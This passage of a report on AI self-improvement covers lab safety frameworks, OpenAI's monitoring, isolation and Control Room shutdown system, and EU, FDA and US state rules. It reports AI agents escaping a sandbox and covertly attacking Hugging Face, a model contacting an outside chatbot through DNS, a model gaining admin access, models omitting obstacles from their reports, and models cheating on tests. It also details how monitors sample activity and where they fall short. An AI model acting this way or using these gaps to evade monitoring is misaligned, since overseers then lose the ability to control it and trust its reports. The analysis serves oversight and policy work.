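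The 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest value could be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Putting that into their formula raises r to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to 7%, which is below the 9% average. They conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet but could become so soon.

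The same calculation can be applied to the newer staff polls, in which self-rated productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and Anthropic's best internal model. A doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. By one estimate, Anthropic's models have recently improved by roughly 29 points a year, or about 4.5 points in two months. The gap between these two models is probably larger, so even a self-reported doubling may fall short of the threshold.

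### What the doubling adds to the argument

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the best case that progress will compound. She works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the doubled pace and works backwards:

1. Capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
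2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of this number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that the speed-up in researchers' work must now be about tenfold.

If AI already speeds up researchers tenfold, the next model should speed them up more. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as a naive extrapolation of this process, not a firm prediction.

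The squaring in the second step makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. If Anthropic's pace has risen by a factor of 1.4, as Ord estimates, the same equal shares imply that researchers' work has sped up only about threefold before the third step. Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report, but those informal polls can't confirm it.

A faster pace may also have another cause. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology and defines a reproduction number for AI research:

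R = χa / σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder the next improvement is. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 12%, three quarters of the benefit survives, and the next improvement is 15% harder. Then R is 0.6, and the effect shrinks with each cycle. A company could double its research spending and progress faster without changing R. It could also have an R above 1 while progressing slowly enough to look ordinary.

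In this model, a self-amplifying process can include people. χ can be high if people review AI's work quickly and well, and it is low for a fully autonomous system that produces unusable work. A group of companies can have a combined R above 1 when no single company does, because each benefits from the others' discoveries. A study of one company, such as METR's, could miss this effect.

Ball argues that computing power may still explain much of the speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but Anthropic's agents also need compute to write code, design experiments and generate data. Such use can grow quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. An acceleration that depends on such growth would end when the company could no longer afford it. However,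 better models also bring in revenue that pays for more compute, which could support a slower cycle of improvement.

Bottlenecks could also make a real acceleration short-lived. As in a single research project, the parts that AI doesn't speed up limit overall progress. If two parts of a model's development use equal resources and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double. For example, AI may quickly optimise software that is easy to test while the design of new model architectures improves at the old rate. Shortages of data or of compute for experiments could have a similar effect. METR tentatively saw no such limit ahead.

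Ramez Naam, a technology writer, raised a different objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's newer data are good evidence that some acceleration has occurred, but they are weaker evidence against Naam's objection because they mostly measure tasks with clear answers.

### Forecasts and their conditions

Forecasts of self-improving AI can look contradictory because they concern different events.

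| Who | What would have to happen | When, or how likely |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | An AI system exists that could build its own successor autonomously | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | The company has an automated AI researcher | Target: March 2028 |
| Elon Musk, for xAI's Grok models | Model improvement becomes fully automated | Possibly by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 |
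| Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's figures | Claude leads Anthropic's research, then nearly all of it is automated | Mid-2027, then plausibly the end of 2027 |
| Experts and superforecasters surveyed by METR in 2025 | Effective compute, which combines training compute and algorithmic gains, grows three times as fast | By 2029: 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |

Cunningham and colleagues quote Clark as forecasting an AI "powerful enough that it could" build its successor, so his forecast could come true at a company that never lets its AI do so. OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company admits that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In September 2026 it announced only a "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction.

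More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, were more tentative in a paper that same month. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Developing a whole model still involves much more work than one such project.

The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey gives much later dates, but for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. AI could automate its own development long before it met that standard.

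### Where expectations and doubts have missed

Some expectations go well beyond the evidence. Musk's earliest date would require xAI to automate every step in the table of tasks within weeks. Todd's extrapolation is more careful, but Anthropic's published endpoints, under 1% in February and 26% in August, can't support a precise date. If the February figure is taken as 1%, a straight line through the two points reaches 100% in early 2028, while constant percentage growth reaches it before the end of 2026. The remaining work may also be harder to automate than the first 26%, since companies probably automate the easiest tasks first.

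Several sceptics' assessments have also become outdated. In 2025, Ege Erdil, co-founder of a company that builds training data for automating software engineering, said that AI was "very far" from doing fairly simple engineering tasks autonomously. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, which quotes him, also describes tests in which AI did better than human experts on research tasks for the first two hours and then fell behind. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, though the models still often failed at complex debugging. Erdil's other claim, that fully automating AI research would be vastly harder than simple engineering, has held up better.

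Transformer also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could download and fine-tune an open language model on its own by 2028. Irregular's agent did most of this in 2026, when it retrained the open model behind its application without being told to.

Expectations about speed were also too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as thezvi recounts. METR's estimate of a factor of 2 is also several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project that many readers considered extreme. This is a strong reason not to assume that progress will be slow. It is weaker evidence about when people will leave the process, because AI has mostly sped up work that people still direct.

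### What polls have asked the public

In four American polls from September and October 2026, pollsters asked about dangerous or uncontrolled AI, but none of the reported questions was about AI that improves itself or builds its successor.

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% in the same poll thought AI was developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, in which most respondents worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

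The other polls asked about human survival. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. Politico's online survey of 2,064 adults, from 13 to 15 September, asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. In the same survey, 48% wanted a pause in AI development and 31% wanted it to continue.

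These answers suggest strong support for human control, but they do not show where people would draw the line. Someone who wants AI kept under control might accept Claude writing most of Anthropic's code, or might object to any use of AI in building its successor.

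## How AI companies oversee models that help build their successors

People at AI companies still decide which models to train and release, mostly under rules the companies wrote for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a policy on what the company will do as its models become more capable. All three frameworks cover models that speed up AI research.

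### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. To be useful, it needs a definition of the ability, tests for it, someone to decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and safeguards that follow from that decision.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes three kinds of ability that the company tracks because they could lead to severe harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

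OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reads one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The group can recommend approval, more testing or stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

Tests can be inconclusive. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It tightened its controls immediately and kept testing. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. Tightening controls before the results are certain is sensible, because a false alarm causes some delay, but waiting for proof could leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

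OpenAI's 2025 framework set no thresholds for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or undermining safeguards. It listed both as research categories, for which OpenAI was still developing tests. Sandbagging is a particular problem because it could make a model appear to fall below any of the framework's thresholds.

### How the three companies define the threshold

The table compares the thresholds for AI research in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

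| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Strong security, and adequate safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of model improvement takes a fifth as long as in 2024 for several months | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
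| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | AI progress runs at about twice its earlier pace | Further safeguards and reporting, but no automatic pause |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Stronger security, and a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same steps, with a higher level of security |

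Some of these thresholds depend on what a model can do, and others on how fast a company's AI development is progressing. A company can test a model's abilities as soon as the model exists, but it needs months of data to measure a change in the pace of development. By then, the model may already have helped build its successor.

The thresholds also differ widely. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast as before, which would put the company at or near its own threshold. If OpenAI doubled its pace, it would still be far from the fivefold speed-up in its definition of Critical.

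OpenAI's definitions may change, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August 2026 that the company wanted to revise its framework. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. The company also promised to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

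### The first High rating for self-improvement

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra is the first model at this level that the company has released to outside users. OpenAI says none of the GPT-5.6 models, released in July, had reached it.

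An unreleased OpenAI model could have reached the same level before the first released one did, because a company can use a model for research long before it sells access to it.

thezvi quotes the system card's descriptions of five tests.

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Work out from code and logs why a real OpenAI experiment failed |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than an existing one on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
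| NanoGPT | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a fixed budget of time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a competition and make predictions, which OpenAI ranks against reference solutions |

These tests suit the definition of High, which is about help with engineering. Their results can all be checked by a program or against a known answer. The tests therefore provide little evidence of whether Astra can choose a good research question or recognise a weak result, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluations failed to do.

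thezvi describes Astra's NanoGPT score as a huge jump, but would have liked OpenAI to look harder at scores that fell. He considers the tests too narrow to give a full picture, though adequate when combined with what staff learn from using the model. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Astra and Sol are very close. The difference in their ratings therefore probably comes from these research tasks and not from a large gap in general ability.

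OpenAI considered two main ways such a model could cause harm. One is by corrupting research that later decisions depend on. The model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, add security flaws to research software or mislead researchers about an experiment. These actions could look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but they could weaken the next model's safety measures if neither automatic checks nor human reviewers caught them.

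The other is that a research agent gets hold of passwords or a copy of a model's parameters and starts operating without permission.

Some models already give mildly misleading accounts of their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports, under the heading "Blocker Deception", that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher who doesn't hear about an obstacle may trust a result more than they should.

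In response to these risks, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what people intended) and isolated models more strictly during internal training and testing. thezvi credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached the threshold, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough in the cases that matter most.

### Safeguards before staff can use a model

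Many of OpenAI's controls on internal use predate the High rating for self-improvement. They came in with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to act without supervision. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four:

- Encryption and tighter access controls protect saved copies of the model.
- The model must pass a set of alignment tests before staff can use it.
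- Only a limited group can use it at first. Others get it as a coding agent later.
- A monitoring system covers all work in which the model uses tools, and alerts people who can stop the job.

One of the alignment tests closely resembles the permission workaround. The test begins after an automatic reviewer has refused to let the model run a command. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer alternative. It fails if it retries a similar command or exploits a badly configured setting to get round the reviewer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never tried to get round the reviewer.

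In another test, models faced extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the systems around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation, and Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

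These are large improvements, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Six days after release, OpenAI updated the system card to warn that finding no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings. It also clarified how the hacking test related to Astra's training. This matters because a model can learn to avoid one kind of cheating without becoming more trustworthy in general.

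During internal testing before release, an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*. A model with that kind of access might be able to change the logs, tests or permissions used to oversee it.

### Anthropic's test for dramatic acceleration

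Anthropic's threshold has caused more dispute because the company is so close to it. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was below the threshold, but METR thought the company might already have crossed it. Rodriguez reports that in November Anthropic told prospective investors it had.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what has to double. If Anthropic's pace has doubled but would be 1.2 times the old one without AI, as METR's best guesses imply, AI's own effect is

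2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

Overall progress would then meet a twofold test, but AI's own contribution would not. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up its research, which suggests that only AI's contribution counts.

The uncertainty in the measurements is a bigger problem. METR's range is so wide that nobody could say with confidence whether Anthropic was above or below 2. OpenAI was similarly unsure about Astra's hacking ability and acted as if the model might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported that it was below the threshold, although its private estimate was only just under 2. OpenAI's approach is better for a threshold meant to give early warning.

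Anthropic once promised in its policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now relies on published plans for future safeguards and regular risk reports.

Anthropic would find it hard to claim such a lead now. Epoch AI's index puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about level with GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi notes. Unless other evidence shows a clear lead, crossing the threshold would most likely result in stronger safeguards and another report, while development continues.

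### Two escapes and the pauses that followed

OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026, mainly after its models had broken out of isolated environments.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's safeguards did not stop them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to the technical report it published in August.

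OpenAI then suspended research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the new security requirements brought significant costs and delays.

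In September, a model in training used a mistake in OpenAI's network settings to contact an outside chatbot through DNS queries, which normally look up the addresses of websites. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

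| What prompted the pause | What OpenAI stopped | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face in July | Risky work in research clusters, and two weeks of training on models intended for release | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring and stricter alignment requirements |
| The finding in August that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | OpenAI brought each job into line with the controls |
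| The same two concerns | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | New safety and security requirements; the run restarted on 28 August |
| The breach of isolation in September | Training of the most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet |

The dates and conditions for October come from The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI set the conditions for ending each pause and judged for itself when it had met them.

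Both escapes involved a failure of isolation, and the September one came within weeks of OpenAI restarting its largest run under stricter requirements. Detection was much faster in September, when OpenAI found the breach in minutes, than in July, when tracing the attack to its agents took days. Two incidents can't establish how reliable the monitoring is, because OpenAI can only count the breaches it notices.

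None of these pauses resulted from a self-improvement threshold. The August finding, which concerned cybersecurity, does show that a threshold can interrupt development. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first released model to reach High for self-improvement, and that rating came out on the day of its release.

### How OpenAI now controls its research models

OpenAI's current arrangements, set out in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), divide a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and require a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, the company is least sure how a model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, so the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the product.

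**Isolation.** OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. If one barrier fails, another may still hold. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, reach the internet or contact off-limits agents.

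This test is harder to pass than a fixed checklist because the attackers improve along with the models they test. But a model could deliberately leave an escape route unreported to keep it open, so OpenAI also needs testers that do not share the model's weaknesses.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI described its monitoring system in October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, it has four layers. The first three work as follows:

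1. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use for signs of deception, unauthorised actions or attempts to manipulate a test.
3. If the reviewer finds something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence.

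If the problem may need intervention, the system alerts human responders.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer to the reviewer. This is better at finding repeated misbehaviour than a single incident. If the classifiers miss the same behaviour n times, and each case has an independent 5% chance of review, the chance that the reviewer sees at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

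This is 5% for one case, about 51% for 14 and about 90% for 45. Frontier reinforcement learning and employees' coding agents skip the first layer, so the reviewer checks all of their activity. Full review makes sense here because these activities are the most likely to affect the next model.

Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also relies heavily on AI models to review other models, and a reviewer can share the blind spots of the model it reviews. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the written reasoning of the company's newer models has become harder to monitor.

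OpenAI tested the system by replaying the records of the Hugging Face attack. The new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew about the attack when it built this version, so the replay is weaker evidence than the unplanned September incident.

**Blocking.** Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, can stop any research job that uses a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how. Each job gets an ID when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the program that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still valid. If a monitor or a person has cancelled the job, the model produces no more output for it.

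The block can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the program briefly stores recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, it blocks every request. In November these controls already applied to frontier research, and OpenAI was extending them to other work. The company also checks for models running outside the system.

OpenAI put the block in the program that runs the models because research code is scattered and changes often. When AI agents write much of that code, this placement also keeps them from changing the block, just as they shouldn't be able to change an approval gate.

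**Incident response.** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Control Room adds 35 seconds, so the whole process should take little more than an hour.

An hour would have been enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from their sandbox to Hugging Face. A faster attack could do its damage before anyone intervened. Pausing when in doubt is still a good rule, since otherwise an agent could keep working while people argued about what it was doing.

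Every research job that lets a model act as an agent now needs an approved safety case. For example, researchers who want a model to practise repairing software might claim that it can't reach the internet, and cite the results of attempted escapes. They might also claim that the monitor would notice an escape attempt, and cite tests in which a model tries to evade the monitor.

Writing the safety case before a job starts helps staff respond if someone later finds a mistake in the network settings. They can look up every job whose safety case assumed that the network was secure, and stop those jobs first. But a safety case is limited by its evidence, and one written before the September breach could have cited sound isolation tests and still missed the faulty setting.

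### Companies as their own judges

A company has a conflict of interest when it writes the definition, runs the tests, decides the result and profits from the release. OpenAI addresses this partly through internal checks. The Safety Advisory Group may review the company's decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, although the Foundation is a nonprofit.

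OpenAI also uses outside testers, which for GPT-6.2 included the UK's AI Security Institute and Irregular for cybersecurity, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research for biology. Sequitur found large improvements in biological ability where OpenAI's own tests had found very little progress. This kind of disagreement is a good reason to have outsiders test research ability as well. These testers would need access to OpenAI's internal tools and problems, because a model's effect on research depends on how the company uses it.

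Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. Yeni Şafak, which reports this, doesn't describe what the officials tested, so the lack of requested changes is weak evidence that the measures were adequate.

The strongest point in OpenAI's favour is that it has made real sacrifices, delaying large training runs and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that OpenAI must be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" if it isn't confident enough in safety. But OpenAI stopped after an attack on another firm, and it has not yet shown that it would stop because of a threshold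 alone, with a competitor close behind and no incident in the news.

Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, called the company's August safeguards "by no means sufficient" because models were improving so quickly, according to Mint's *When AI goes rogue*. In September, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) quoted a warning from OpenAI's Pachocki that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

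OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that they can't solve the problem alone. On 31 August Anthropic called for the industry to coordinate on safety and on how fast it develops more capable models. Three days later OpenAI's Pachocki called for shared safety standards and international coordination. Common standards would reduce the pressure to keep up with a less careful competitor, but someone outside the companies would still have to check whether each company met them. Both have promised to admit embedded evaluators, who could do some of that checking.

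## Law, standards and outside inspection

Product law usually assumes that people use the version of a product that was assessed before sale. An agent that saves its own skills can differ from the assessed version after a day's work. The European Union's AI Act and American rules for medical devices address this by letting a developer describe some later changes in advance. A few other laws cover models that AI companies use internally, and outside inspectors have begun working inside two of those companies.

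### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest product requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling such a system, the provider (normally the company that developed it) must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, logging and human oversight. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider does this assessment itself.

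These duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

These rules would usually not cover the permission workaround, because a coding assistant is not normally high-risk, but they would cover an agent that screens job applications. A change to that agent after sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the agent's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

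If the hiring agent saves a skill for reading a new CV format, the change is unplanned but probably doesn't affect the agent's compliance. A skill that marks down applicants with career gaps could make the agent less accurate or more discriminatory, and would then count as a substantial modification. The provider may have to test the agent to find out which kind of skill it has saved.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change is not substantial if the provider determined the change and its effect on performance at the first assessment. The technical documentation must describe the change and the measures that will keep the system compliant. The Act doesn't define "continue to learn", but an agent that saves skills plausibly qualifies even if its model's parameters never change.

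Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, the hiring agent might favour graduates of a few universities. Recruiters then interview mostly those graduates, and the agent treats the resulting hires as evidence that it was right. Developers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The rule suits agents with memory, because a conclusion that an agent saves becomes an input to its later work. But the rule concerns bias, so applying it to a permission workaround would be a stretch.

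High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications. Providers and customers must store the logs they control for at least six months. A bad skill can last much longer, and a log of events may not show which later skills came from the bad one.

The Act requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It doesn't require anyone to approve each change, so a supervisor might be able to stop the agent without knowing that it had saved a new skill.

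### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed system. Since December 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends a plan in three parts:

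1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes, and states whether each will happen automatically and whether it will reach every device or only some.
2. The modification protocol explains which data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain and test the software, what results count as a pass, and how users will get the update.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

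A plan for software that looks for lung tumours on images from two models of scanner might allow retraining on images from another scanner, provided the new version finds at least as many tumours in a separate test set as the old one, with no more false alarms. If the new version fails, the old one stays in use. The plan could not cover a change that made the software look for a different disease, because that would be a new intended use.

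| | EU exception for systems that continue to learn | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer describes | Changes to the system and its performance | Specific modifications and their risks |
| What the developer tests | Whether the system still complies with the Act | Each modification, against pass marks in the plan |
| What needs no new approval | Changes that the technical documentation covers | Changes that follow the plan and keep the intended use |
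| Who accepts the description | Often the provider itself | The FDA |

The FDA's plan is a stronger check than the EU exception, mainly because a regulator reads it before the first change. Under the EU exception, a provider that assesses its own hiring agent also decides whether its description of future changes is good enough.

### Applying these rules to an agent that writes skills

The provider of the hiring agent can't list its future skills, because the agent hasn't yet encountered the problems that will lead it to create them. The provider could instead describe how the agent adds skills. The agent may save procedures for reading and sorting applications, may use only the tools it already has, and must pass fixed tests before a skill takes effect. This resembles the FDA's modification protocol, with an approval gate serving the same purpose as the pass marks.

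Such a description is adequate for narrow skills. For example, if the agent learns to read a new CV format, the provider can specify beforehand that it must extract the same facts from a person's CV in either format.

Approving changes in advance fails for open-ended skills because nobody can state their effect beforehand. A regulator could not check a description such as "The agent will get better at choosing applicants". The tests are also written before the skills exist. If they measure only accuracy, they will pass a skill that reads CVs faster by sending applicants' personal data to an unapproved outside service.

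Combined effects are even harder to describe, because no one writing an impact assessment can predict how 70 skills will interact before any of them exist. In one Self-Healing Harness run, combined effects may have outweighed the benefit of rules that had each passed the gate.

Requiring new approval for every skill an agent saves is not realistic. The FDA aims to decide most applications for moderate-risk devices within 90 days of review time. At that pace, an agent that saved one skill a day would have about 90 waiting before the first decision.

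A better plan would keep permissions, data sources and tests out of the agent's reach, as a sound approval gate does, and limit how many skills can accumulate before the provider repeats the full assessment. Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's guidance sets such a limit.

Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the hiring agent writes a harmful skill while working for a customer, the Act doesn't clearly settle whether the customer or the original provider counts as having made the change.

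### Laws that reach models inside their developer

Rules that start with a sale miss the period when a company uses an unreleased model for its own research.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

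The EU AI Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased research model would therefore probably escape most of the Act's duties. The Act doesn't mention research automation, but the EU's voluntary code of practice lists it and self-improvement among the capabilities developers should consider when assessing risks.

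California's SB 53 regulates more of what developers do inside the company. Since 1 January 2026, it has applied to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from their internal use of a model, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use. All covered developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and the law protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers.

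From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours.

Both frameworks must cover models in internal use, but neither law requires disclosure specific to automated research, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also found that early transparency laws do not focus on signs that AI research is becoming automated. A company could comply fully without revealing how much of its research is done by AI.

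IFP adds that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face. California's definition of a critical incident generally requires death, injury or a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawsuit can still penalise a company for past failures, though it comes too late to serve as a warning. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

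Two bills in Congress would cover more of what happens inside a company.

| Law or bill | Status | What it requires for models in internal use | Does it mention research automation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025 | Little until the model goes on the market | Only in the voluntary code |
| California SB 53 | Applied since January 2026 | A public framework, summaries of risk assessments, incident reports | No specific disclosure |
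| New York RAISE Act | Applies from January 2027 | A public framework, incident reports | No specific disclosure |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, July 2026 | Confidential risk reports to the Department of Commerce, incident reports within 72 hours | Not in the provisions that IFP describes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill, June 2026 | Reports on models that show certain abilities or behaviour | Yes |

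The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report if an internal model, without prompting, showed that it could materially speed up or automate AI research. Of the five, this is the closest to a rule about self-improvement. But the words "without prompting" could leave a large gap, because most AI research by models starts with a researcher's instruction.

### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

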